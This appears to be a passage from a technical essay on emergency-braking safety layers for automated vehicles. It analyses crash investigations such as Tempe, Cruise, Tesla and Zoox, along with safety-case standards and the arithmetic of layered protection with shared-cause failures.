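In a 30-degree dive at 250 m/s, an aircraft that takes one second to roll and begin a pull-up with a net acceleration of 4 g (about 39 m/s²) would lose 125 m during the delay and 214 m in the curve, so it would need about 340 m of height to recover. At 45 degrees it would need about 640 m. The real system uses a detailed model of the aircraft instead of this simple formula.

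The designers of Auto GCAS required it first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to prevent a collision. Fighter pilots deliberately fly low and dive towards the ground, so a system that intervened early would spoil training and combat flights, and pilots would switch it off. Auto GCAS therefore waits until a competent pilot would already have begun to recover. Production AEB follows a similar principle, but real threats are harder to distinguish from ordinary driving because drivers routinely pass close to other vehicles.

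In a 2016 training flight over Arizona, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn and his F-16 went into a steep dive. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out while his instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for him to recover. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten F-16s and their pilots. Investigators could use flight data from each event to judge whether the aircraft would have hit the ground. This makes the record much clearer than a percentage fall in car crashes, although it still depends on a judgement about what the pilot would have done.

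The F-16's system also has an easier problem than a car's emergency braking, because the ground doesn't move and the Air Force can map it before the flight. An aircraft usually has empty sky above it, whereas a braking car may have a truck close behind. The system still depends on an accurate map and navigation, and it does not protect against other aircraft or a new tower missing from its data.

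Learned controllers have flown a modified F-16 called the X-62A, first in December 2022 and then in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over, but DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the programme, said they did not need to during the dogfights. It is unclear whether Auto GCAS or a similar layer was active on those flights. Auto GCAS's record of saves comes from flights by human pilots, whose typical failures, such as losing consciousness, have no equivalent in software.

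## Incidents in which emergency braking was missing, late or mistaken

Crash statistics can show how often AEB helps, but not why it failed in a particular collision. Investigators can often work that out for an automated car, because the car records what its sensors detected and what its software commanded. Each incident below raises the questions of whether braking could have prevented the collision, whether the car had a short-horizon braking layer and if so whether it acted, and what information the car needed beyond distance and speed.

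### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a main road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was using the car to test its automated driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lighting. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

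| Time before impact | Speed | How the software classified the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Unknown object, stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | about 44.8 mph | Vehicle or unknown object by turns, either stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle, at first stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
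| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object, stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle, fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle, fully in the car's path |
| Impact | 39 mph | |

Braking could have prevented this collision. With a delay of 0.3 s and braking at 7 m/s², a car at this speed stops in about 34 m. The Volvo was 74 m away 3.9 s before impact, so it could have begun to brake as late as 1.8 s before impact and still stopped in time. Local police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, in which case it could have waited until about 1.5 s before impact.

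The software did not brake because it never predicted that the woman would walk into the car's lane. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and could no longer use them to calculate her path. It then treated her as stationary or assumed that she would continue along her lane, like a typical vehicle or bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

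The car had no estimate of her sideways speed, which a tracker can calculate from successive positions without knowing what the object is. Trying to classify her made the prediction worse than it would have been without classification. A layer that ignored sideways movement would have done little better, because she was outside the car's lane until about 1.5 s before impact.

### Action suppression

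According to *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second, a delay called "action suppression", while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres.

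If the danger remained after that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The design therefore ruled out emergency braking that would only have made an unavoidable impact less severe.

In Tempe the suppression began 1.2 s before impact, when the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian, and the car travelled 19 of those metres while it lasted. The system alerted the operator only 0.2 s before impact, too late for anyone to respond. She had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds, towards where she had put her phone. She turned the wheel 0.02 s before impact and braked 0.7 s after it. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor management of safety risks and of its operators as contributing factors.

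The next table uses the impact-speed formula to estimate what earlier braking could have achieved, assuming a delay of 0.3 s. Its figures are calculated from the NTSB's record of the car's speed and are not findings of the investigation.

| Brake command given | Impact speed at 7 m/s² | Impact speed at 0.92 g |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s before impact | 8.5 m/s | None, car stops about 1 m short |
| 1.2 s before impact | 12 m/s | 9 m/s |
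| 0.2 s before impact | No reduction | No reduction |

The actual impact speed was 17.4 m/s. Braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 s before impact would have roughly halved the car's kinetic energy in the collision, and braking at 0.92 g would have cut it to a quarter.

Removing the one-second wait alone would not have achieved this. Braking could build up at no more than 5 m/s³, so it would have taken 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time left. Even if the software had started to brake immediately, the car would have hit the woman at 15 to 17 m/s. This limit, which made the ride smoother, was almost as harmful here as the suppression.

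A check for false alarms doesn't have to take that long. Pan and colleagues' corridor monitor adds only about a tenth of a second for each extra scan it waits for.

### The Volvo's own emergency brake

The car came with an AEB system called City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber had it switched off whenever the automated driving system was in control. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for which system's command took priority if both commanded braking.

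Volvo later simulated how City Safety would have responded. Volvo ran 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction, with the car moving as it had that night. The system warned 2.5 s before impact and braked 1.4 s before impact. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

These results are plausible but probably optimistic. With a 0.3 s delay and braking at 0.92 g from 1.4 s, the impact-speed formula gives about 8 mph, which agrees with Volvo's figure. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. According to the NTSB, City Safety could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. From nearly 44 mph, that leaves an impact speed of at least 14 mph, which is hard to reconcile with Volvo's result. Even at 14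 mph, the car would have hit with about an eighth of the energy it had in the real collision.

The NTSB concluded that disabling City Safety without fully replacing it removed a layer of redundancy. Robert Sumwalt, then the agency's chairman, made the same point to a Senate committee in *Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019).

Uber had resolved both technical objections by the time it resumed testing in December 2018. It had moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command would take priority, and City Safety now stayed on. Uber had also removed action suppression, allowed braking to reduce the severity of a crash, raised the limit on braking build-up to 20 m/s³, and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Uber then ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that the software classified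 the woman correctly 88 m away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

Uber also reported that these changes had not increased false alarms. That is weak evidence about driving at 45 mph, because the new tests took place at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

### Zoox's recall for unnecessary hard braking

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable. In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox test vehicles within four days, and both riders were hurt. In Las Vegas, the vehicle braked too hard for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco, according to Zoox, the motorcycle came up quickly between lanes of traffic and was crossing behind the vehicle when the software wrongly predicted a collision.

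Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 over two faults, after it had already updated their software. Claims Journal (2025) reports that one of the faults involved a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk. Zoox had argued to NHTSA that neither fault was a defect, because the situations were rare and the consequences mild. It also said neither had recurred since 28 April 2024.

*Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) reports NHTSA's own analysis of Zoox's hard-braking records, which covered more than those two crashes. NHTSA found that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four involved a vulnerable road user, meaning a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

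The Zoox vehicles' braking contributed to these collisions, so more braking could not have prevented them. The recall documents attribute the braking only to the driving software in general, so the incidents are not evidence for or against Zoox's separate Collision Avoidance System. The software needed to predict the cyclist's behavior better to avoid braking unnecessarily, and to take account of the traffic behind to judge how dangerous hard braking would be.

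How hard a car brakes in a false stop can determine whether the vehicle behind hits it. In an invented example, a car and a motorcycle 5 m behind it are both travelling at 10 m/s, and the rider takes one second to react before braking at 7 m/s². If the car brakes at 7 m/s², the motorcycle hits it at a closing speed of 7 m/s. If the car brakes at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by only 2.6 m and they do not touch. A layer could therefore brake gently on weak evidence and harder once the evidence is strong, but gentle braking uses up room that the car will need if the threat is real.

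### Driver-assisted cars that hit parked emergency vehicles

In August 2021 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla cars that had hit stationary emergency vehicles while Autopilot was on. Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. In *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the agency analysed 16 crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, all on motorway-type roads.

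In most of these crashes, the car probably had enough room to brake. Where NHTSA had video, an attentive driver could have seen the scene an average of eight seconds before impact. A car at 30 m/s covers 240 m in that time and can stop in 79 m on a dry road with a half-second delay before braking. But some warnings may have been much shorter than the average, and a driver may see flashing lights long before a car's sensors can detect the vehicle beneath them.

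Still, the drivers did not respond in time. NHTSA had detailed data for 11 of the crashes, and no driver in those crashes took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the collision.

The collision warning sounded in most of the 16 crashes, and AEB intervened in about half. In its summary, NHTSA does not say when AEB braked or how fast the cars were moving at impact. At motorway speed, late braking would have slowed the cars only a little. If AEB triggers one second before contact at 30 m/s, with a 0.3 s delay and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car still hits the obstacle at about 25 m/s.

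NHTSA does not explain why AEB stayed inactive in the other crashes. The systems may have discounted radar returns from stationary objects, but the published analysis neither confirms nor rules this out. Drivers can also use cues unrelated to closing speed, such as flashing lights and a row of cones, which mean that a lane may be blocked. A car that recognised these cues could slow down hundreds of metres away. In 2021 NHTSA asked Tesla about software changes intended to help its cars detect emergency lights in the dark.

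The inquiry eventually covered many other kinds of crash. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), NHTSA reports on 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially said to have been on. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. The agency could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
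|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 |
| Less than 2 s | 8 |

At 30 m/s on a dry road, the latest safe TTC is 2.6 s with a half-second delay. So a layer that detected each hazard as soon as a driver could have seen it would have had time to stop in at least the 59 crashes with five seconds or more, and probably in many of the others. Braking for obstacles would not have prevented another 145 crashes, in which the car lost grip and direction, often on a wet road.

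Some of the frontal crashes involved vehicles crossing the road. In July 2023 a Tesla travelling at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer, and NHTSA found that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. Sumwalt had described similar fatal crashes in Florida in 2016 and 2019. A layer that reacts only to objects already in the car's lane has less time to respond to a crossing lorry than to one parked there.

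In December 2023 Tesla recalled its cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to keep drivers attentive. The remedy addressed driver attention, not braking. NHTSA then closed its inquiry and opened another into whether the remedy worked.

### Cruise and the movement after impact

On the night of 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Her injuries were severe. In January 2024 Cruise published a law firm's investigation with a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both.

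| Time before contact with the Cruise car | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 s | The other car, a Nissan, hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| 2.0 s | Cruise's software stops tracking her continuously |
| 0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 m ahead |
| 0.41 s | The car's collision checker predicts an imminent collision |
| 0.25 s | The car commands braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |

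The collision checker appears to have worked as a last layer of protection should. The software was recognising the pedestrian only intermittently by then, and the car braked because it had detected "occupied space" in front of it. But braking had reduced its speed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided contact if it had requested braking at least 0.78 s beforehand. Koopman correctly concludes that stopping in time was physically possible, but the woman landed in the lane at the very moment braking had to be requested, so the car would have had no time to detect her there and decide to brake. Requesting braking 0.41 s before contact would have helped only slightly, because with a 0.3 s delay and braking at 1 g, the car would still have hit her at about 16 mph.

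In practice, the Cruise car could have avoided the collision only by reacting when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. It was then travelling at 17.6 mph, about 23 m from where it later hit her, and could have stopped in about 7 m. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted at that point. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures unless it assumed a slow reaction. Its finding that a reasonable human driver would probably not have stopped in time is better supported, because it allowed two to three seconds for a person to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

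A closing-speed rule would not have triggered braking at the first impact, because the pedestrian was still in the next lane. The software did not account for the fact that someone who has just been hit by a car may be thrown in any direction. Exponent found that it compared the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian with its own path, but did not check whether those two might collide with each other.

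The car had also driven with little caution a few seconds earlier, when it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian crossed its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be clear in time. The prediction was correct, but Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks prompted NHTSA to investigate whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians.

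The car stopped 1.78 s after hitting the pedestrian, with her underneath, but moved off again a twentieth of a second later and dragged her for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Its collision-detection system had wrongly identified a side impact, and the programmed response was to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but a map error made the software reject that position. The car stopped again only because her body was resisting its movement and the software had registered a fault in the rotation of the wheels.

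At this stage the car only had to stay where it was, so braking was not the problem. A layer that measured distance and closing speed would have let it set off, because it was stationary and the road ahead was clear. The car's own body hid the person from its lidar. In its recall, Cruise acknowledged that the same response could follow a collision with any pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

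A braking layer therefore needs a rule for what to do after contact as well as when to brake. Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for a remote operator's approval, much as Nesti and colleagues' rover waits for its operator after a safety stop. A car that waits on a public road will sometimes block traffic after a trivial bump, but that is a minor problem compared with the risk of driving over someone.

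### Zoox's recalls for a person beside the car and for smoke

Zoox corrected a related fault in May 2025. An e-scooter rider hit a stationary, empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then began to move, but did not touch the rider. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that Zoox submitted to NHTSA, a vehicle that was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 m/s could lose track of a person lying in certain places next to it. Zoox suspended its driverless service, updated the software and recalled 270 vehicles.

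A car moving at 0.5 m/s with a half-second delay stops in less than 0.3 m, so a collision at this speed is physically easy to avoid. But a stationary car has no closing speed, so its TTC is infinite and its stopping distance is zero. A person lying alongside is outside the corridor straight ahead, although a wheel may reach them if the car turns as it sets off. The layer would need a separate rule that the space around the car must be clear before it moves, and sensors that cover the ground beside it. If those sensors had a blind spot, the layer would also have to keep a record that someone had been there.

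Zoox says a separate system runs in parallel, detects impacts and notifies its remote staff. The recall report cites this system as a reason the fault did not pose the same risk at higher speeds. The report does not describe any action by a braking layer in the San Francisco incident.

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle drove into a fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and that firefighters had not yet closed off with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. It reversed out with guidance from a remote employee, and firefighters placed cones across two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 vehicles and describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox found no other such event in its records.

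There was no collision for braking to prevent, and the report does not identify which part of the software commanded the hard stop. A closing-speed rule does not cover smoke. Pek and Althoff's rule of driving slowly enough to stop within the visible distance would partly help, but only if the car detected that smoke was limiting its view. Even at a safe speed, the car could obstruct firefighters or drive over a hose, and to keep away altogether it would have to recognise an emergency scene.

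NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* covers 332 Zoox vehicles that could cross lane lines unnecessarily at or near junctions. A braking layer would not keep such a vehicle in its lane, and it could respond to an oncoming car only once their paths conflicted.

### Why these cases cannot give rates

A single well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible and explain how it happened. The Tempe records show that a car can detect someone for more than five seconds and still not brake, and which design decisions were responsible. Engineers can check other vehicles for the same decisions before another fatal crash.

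Estimating how often such failures happen requires the number of opportunities for failure as well as the number of failures. The NTSB reports that Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe test route about 50,000 times. One fatal collision in 50,000 trips gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of one in two million to one in 9,000. Even that range is unreliable, since people examine this route only because someone died there.

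The way investigators select cases also distorts any percentage calculated from them. AEB intervened in about half of the 16 Tesla crashes into emergency and maintenance vehicles, but this is not its success rate, because a set of crashes excludes every collision that AEB prevented.

Crash records are also incomplete. NHTSA found that Tesla received data mainly from crashes in which an airbag or similar device had fired. Airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to US police, and a damaged antenna or poor mobile connection can prevent a car from reporting even a severe crash. Zoox's recall chronology describes two collisions, while NHTSA counted four. That recall covered all 258 vehicles that ran the software, not just those that braked wrongly.

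Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB's figures do not separate stops for real hazards from false alarms, or from cases in which the driver behind was not paying attention, so they do not show how often the cars braked unnecessarily.

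## What a braking layer contributes to a safety case

Before a driverless vehicle carries passengers, its developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case sets out that argument, and a braking layer can support part of it. The *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) from Motional, Hyundai's robotaxi company, defines a safety case as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is free of unreasonable risk for a given use in a defined operating environment.

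### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case begins with a claim about the whole vehicle and breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can settle each one. One narrow claim might be that a car will not hit a stationary obstacle in its lane at up to 50 km/h on a dry road. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 21 m to stop. The supporting argument could be that the braking layer detects every obstacle at least 0.5 m tall from 25 m away, that its command always reaches the brakes, and that the brakes deliver the assumed deceleration. The evidence could include an analysis of the lidar's geometry, fault tests on the electronics and brake tests on a track.

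The operating conditions are part of the claim. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 4 m/s², the car needs 31 m to stop, so a detection range of 25 m no longer supports the claim. The developer must then lower the speed, extend the detection range or keep the car off wet roads.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls for each step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that a claim must be true if everything beneath it is true. A car that stopped in all 30 track tests could still fail to stop on the road, so inferring one from the other is not deductive. To make it deductive, the developer would have to add the claim that the tests represent every obstacle and surface in the operating conditions, and would need evidence for that claim.

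### What the three standards ask for

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily a driver could prevent it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. For a braking layer, one such hazard arises when a processor fault blocks the brake command or sends one for no reason.

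Learned software fits this scheme badly. As *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains, a trained model has some error rate even when nothing has malfunctioned, and developers can only estimate that rate statistically. Training can also produce different solutions, which makes earlier safety assessments hard to reuse.

ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but whose design is not good enough for the situation. For example, a fault-free lidar may get no return from a black tyre lying on the road. Under the standard, developers search for conditions that trigger such failures and show that the risk from both known and unknown conditions is acceptably low.

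UL 4600 applies to the safety case itself. It lists the subjects that a case for an autonomous product must address, and it requires independent assessment and monitoring once the product is in use. It sets no maximum crash rate or minimum braking performance, so the developer has to justify its own limits for both.

A safety case that relies on a braking layer must also cover each way the layer's command can go wrong. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) analyses missing, unexpected, delayed and insufficient braking by AEB. A test that records only whether the layer braked would count a delayed or insufficient command as a success.

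### Hazards that the layer leaves open

Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) groups hazards into architectural, behavioural and in-service operational ones. A braking layer mainly addresses one behavioural hazard, in which the learned controller drives towards something the car could still stop for, so the other hazards need separate protection.

Braking cannot stop another driver from running a red light and hitting the car from the side, and Waymo (2022) accepts that some multi-vehicle crashes cannot be avoided. Hard braking can also make a rear-end collision more likely.

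When a car has wrongly pulled out at a junction, braking can be the wrong correction. Suppose it pulls out at 5 m/s across the path of a second car that is 30 m away and travelling at 15 m/s. The first car must travel 8 m to clear the second car's path, which takes 1.6 s. The second car arrives after 2 s, so the first car gets across if it keeps going. If its braking layer brakes, it stops after about 4 m, in the second car's path. If the second driver takes 1.5 s to react, the second car needs 39 m to stop and will hit it. A wide turn poses a similar problem. According to NHTSA, a Zoox robotaxi making one crossed partly into the opposing lane in August 2025.

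A layer that can only brake may stop the car in a dangerous place, such as on a railway crossing or just beyond a bend on a motorway. A driver who comes round the bend at 30 m/s, sees the stopped car 80 m ahead and takes 1.5 s to react will hit it at about 20 m/s. The car needs steering, a map and knowledge of the traffic around it to find a better place to stop. Motional's "minimum risk maneuver" for faults may include moving to a safe stopping place.

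If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 10 m ahead, the car's initial speed affects the outcome more than the braking layer's delay does. At 50 km/h with a half-second delay, the car hits the pedestrian at about 44 km/h. Halving the delay reduces the impact speed only to 36 km/h. At 30 km/h, the car stops in about 9 m even with the half-second delay.

Once the tyres are sliding, braking harder cannot restore their grip and may make the car harder to steer. The car needs stability control to limit the skid, and it should slow down before it reaches a slippery bend.

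A braking layer can miss harms that don't involve an obstacle in the car's path. Smoke has no solid surface to measure, yet NHTSA lists reduced visibility near an emergency scene as a crash risk in Zoox's smoke recall. A trench may return no lidar points at all. A stationary car has a stopping distance of zero, but it can still trap a passenger during a battery fire or block an ambulance.

### The arithmetic of layered protection

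Suppose the learned controller creates a conflict that requires emergency braking once every 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ times an hour. If the braking layer fails in 1 per cent of those conflicts, collisions occur at a rate of 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ an hour, or once every 10 million hours.

This multiplication is valid only if the layer's 1 per cent failure rate applies to the conflicts that the learned controller actually creates. Suppose instead that 10 per cent of conflicts have a cause, such as dense spray, that also blinds the layer. The layer fails in all of these and in 1 per cent of the rest:

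10⁻⁵ × (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 1.09 × 10⁻⁶ an hour

The result is about one collision every 920,000 hours, or 11 times the rate without shared causes. The next table gives the results for other values.

| Conflicts with a shared cause | Collisions per hour if the layer fails in 1% of the rest | If it fails in 0.1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
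| 10% | 10.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 10.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

With no shared causes, making the layer ten times more reliable reduces collisions by 90 per cent. When 10 per cent of conflicts have a shared cause, the same improvement reduces collisions by only 7 per cent. The developer would then do better to look for shared causes, since halving them would reduce collisions by about 45 per cent.

The shared fraction is very hard to measure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the layer fails in less than 1 per cent of real conflicts, a developer would need to observe about 300 of them without a failure. At one conflict every 100,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours of driving. Researchers therefore create conflicts artificially. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) injects missed detections into the learned system and treats the causes of such faults as out of scope. Such injection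 tests whether the layer responds to a missed obstacle, but it cannot reveal shared causes, because the injected fault does not affect the layer's own sensor or software.

A safety case should also count the harm the layer causes. If one false stop in 1,000 leads to a collision from behind, a layer that stops falsely once every 10,000 hours adds 10⁻⁷ collisions an hour, which equals the rate of collisions it fails to prevent when there are no shared causes. At one false stop every 100 hours, it would add 10⁻⁵ collisions an hour and cancel its entire benefit, at least as measured by the number of collisions.

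The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes three measures that Guerin and colleagues proposed for comparing a system with and without a monitor. Safety gain is the danger that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability loss is the useful operation that the monitor prevents. All three depend on the system around the monitor, so a developer cannot apply values measured with one learned controller to another without new tests.

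### What independence has to mean

Bansal and colleagues point out that two copies of the same system protect against a random fault in one of them but share any error in their algorithms. To reduce shared causes of failure, the braking layer needs both a different way of doing the job and separate resources.

| Resource | What the layer needs | What could still affect both systems |
|---|---|---|
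| Sensors | Its own sensor, preferably of a different type | Fog, spray, mud or a bad mounting position |
| Computing | Its own processor, or strict isolation on a shared one, and separately written software | A shared map, clock or calibration file |
| Power | A supply and wiring that keep working if the main supply fails | Damage where the two circuits run close together |
| Brakes | A command path with priority over the learned controller, and a backup actuator | The tyres and the road |

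The learned controller and the braking layer must rely on the same tyres and road, so a single cause can affect both even if their electronics are completely separate. Ice, for example, can make the controller approach too fast and also make the layer's assumed deceleration wrong.

The design must also specify which of the two systems controls the brakes and throttle. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring* gives an example in which the speed controller keeps accelerating while the AEB brakes. The strain may make braking components fail. A layer that can command the brakes but cannot cut the throttle is therefore only partly independent of the system it is meant to override.

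Motional describes its AEB as an independent layer that runs alongside the main driving system, with dedicated sensing and control hardware. The vehicle also has redundant power supplies, brakes, steering and communication paths. This design addresses several rows of the table, but the description does not measure how often both systems fail together.

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) are sceptical of relying on diverse implementations alone. They note that a second implementation adds less confidence than engineers often assume. Two teams that build different software may still overlook the same unusual obstacle or test against the same list of scenarios.

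### Zoox's estimate of total risk

In August 2026 Zoox published the framework behind its safety case, which includes the independent collision checker that can intervene when the main system plans an unsafe path. Zoox estimates how many miles its robotaxis will drive per collision, per injury and per death, including harm to people outside the vehicle. To do this, it adds the risks from the driving software, the vehicle platform and the fleet's operations, and allows for mistakes by remote staff. Before any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations, Zoox updates the estimate and checks it against a target based on human crash data for similar roads.

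In a hypothetical example, driving software causes 0.5 injuries per million miles and the platform and operations cause 0.1 each, so the total is 0.7, or one injury every 1.4 million miles. A braking layer that halved the injuries from driving software would reduce the total to 0.45, or one every 2.2 million miles. That is a large improvement, but the layer would not reduce the 0.2 from the platform and operations.

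An average can also hide the value of a layer that acts very rarely. Zoox acknowledges that its estimate does not adequately cover rare collision-avoidance scenarios, so it keeps a separate set of simulated tests in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as a nominal human driver. Many of these tests involve pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. For the platform, Zoox follows ISO 26262 and injects faults to check that the vehicle reaches a safe state.

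The published material does not show how independent the checker is from the main system. The checker has its own perception, but Zoox's *Software Engineer* (2026), a job advert from September, describes it as processing raw data from the vehicle's sensor suite. If the main system uses the same sensors, separate software will not help when mud covers them. The advert also describes a team that develops measures of the checker's performance, which suggests that Zoox evaluates it separately, but the company has not published a failure rate.

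The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that Zoox does not report its fleet's result or define "significantly safer" than a human driver. Outsiders can therefore examine the method but not check whether the robotaxis pass. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* notes that the framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification.

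Qi Hommes, who leads Zoox's work on system design and mission assurance, told Axios that 3 million miles of driving give the company "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That confidence may be reasonable for minor collisions, which are fairly common, but not for deaths. Jackson and colleagues put the human rate at about one death per 100 million miles, so we would expect only 0.03 deaths in 3 million miles from a fleet no safer than human drivers. The prediction for deaths therefore has to rest almost entirely on simulation and analysis.

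### Waymo's reference driver

Waymo judges collision avoidance by comparing its cars with a model of a careful, competent human driver. In June 2026 it introduced the latest version, ReD (Reference Driver). An earlier model estimated when an attentive person would react to a threat. ReD also simulates whether the person would brake, swerve or do both, and how they would avoid conflicts in the first place.

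*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind it. The simulated driver continually predicts what nearby vehicles might do, initially expecting them to follow traffic norms. A measure of surprise builds up as events depart from what the driver expected and preferred, and the driver makes a new plan when it reaches a threshold. A good plan keeps the car in its lane at the desired speed while avoiding collisions and situations in which one may become unavoidable.

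The researchers adjusted the model to match human behaviour in two situations, when a lead car brakes and when an oncoming car crosses the centre line. With the same settings, it also reproduced the main human responses in a third, where another driver fails to give way at a junction. This is good evidence that the model is not limited to the cases used to build it, though three situations are a small part of driving. Several of the researchers work for Waymo, the company being evaluated against the benchmark. Waymo has released the code for non-commercial research, so others can check it.

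Waymo also tests its cars in conflicts that other road users start. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues) describes a set of these scenarios that require urgent evasive action. The tests assess the whole driving system, so a good result does not depend on which part of the software prevented the collision. They therefore do not show whether a separate braking layer would work if the main system failed.

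Matching a human driver is a different standard from avoiding every physically avoidable collision. Suppose an obstacle appears 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, and the reference driver takes 1.2 s to react. The driver needs 34 m to stop, so the car hits the obstacle. An automated car that also hits it has matched the benchmark, although a layer with a half-second delay would have stopped in 24 m. On the other hand, the reference driver may slow down near a blind corner, where a layer that brakes only at the last moment would act too late. A developer could test against both the human model and the stopping distance.

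Waymo (2025) uses twelve criteria to decide whether its system is ready for deployment, and states that no single metric or method is enough to evaluate safety. Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, similarly states in *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) that no single piece of evidence captures the whole of safety.

### How much of the argument the layer can carry

Some researchers want to base most of the safety argument on a small, verified layer because nobody can verify the learned system. Jackson and colleagues, like Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, doubt that road testing can make up for this, and cite an estimate that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Verification also takes so much work that a developer can do it for a small layer but not for all the driving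 software. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, took 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years.

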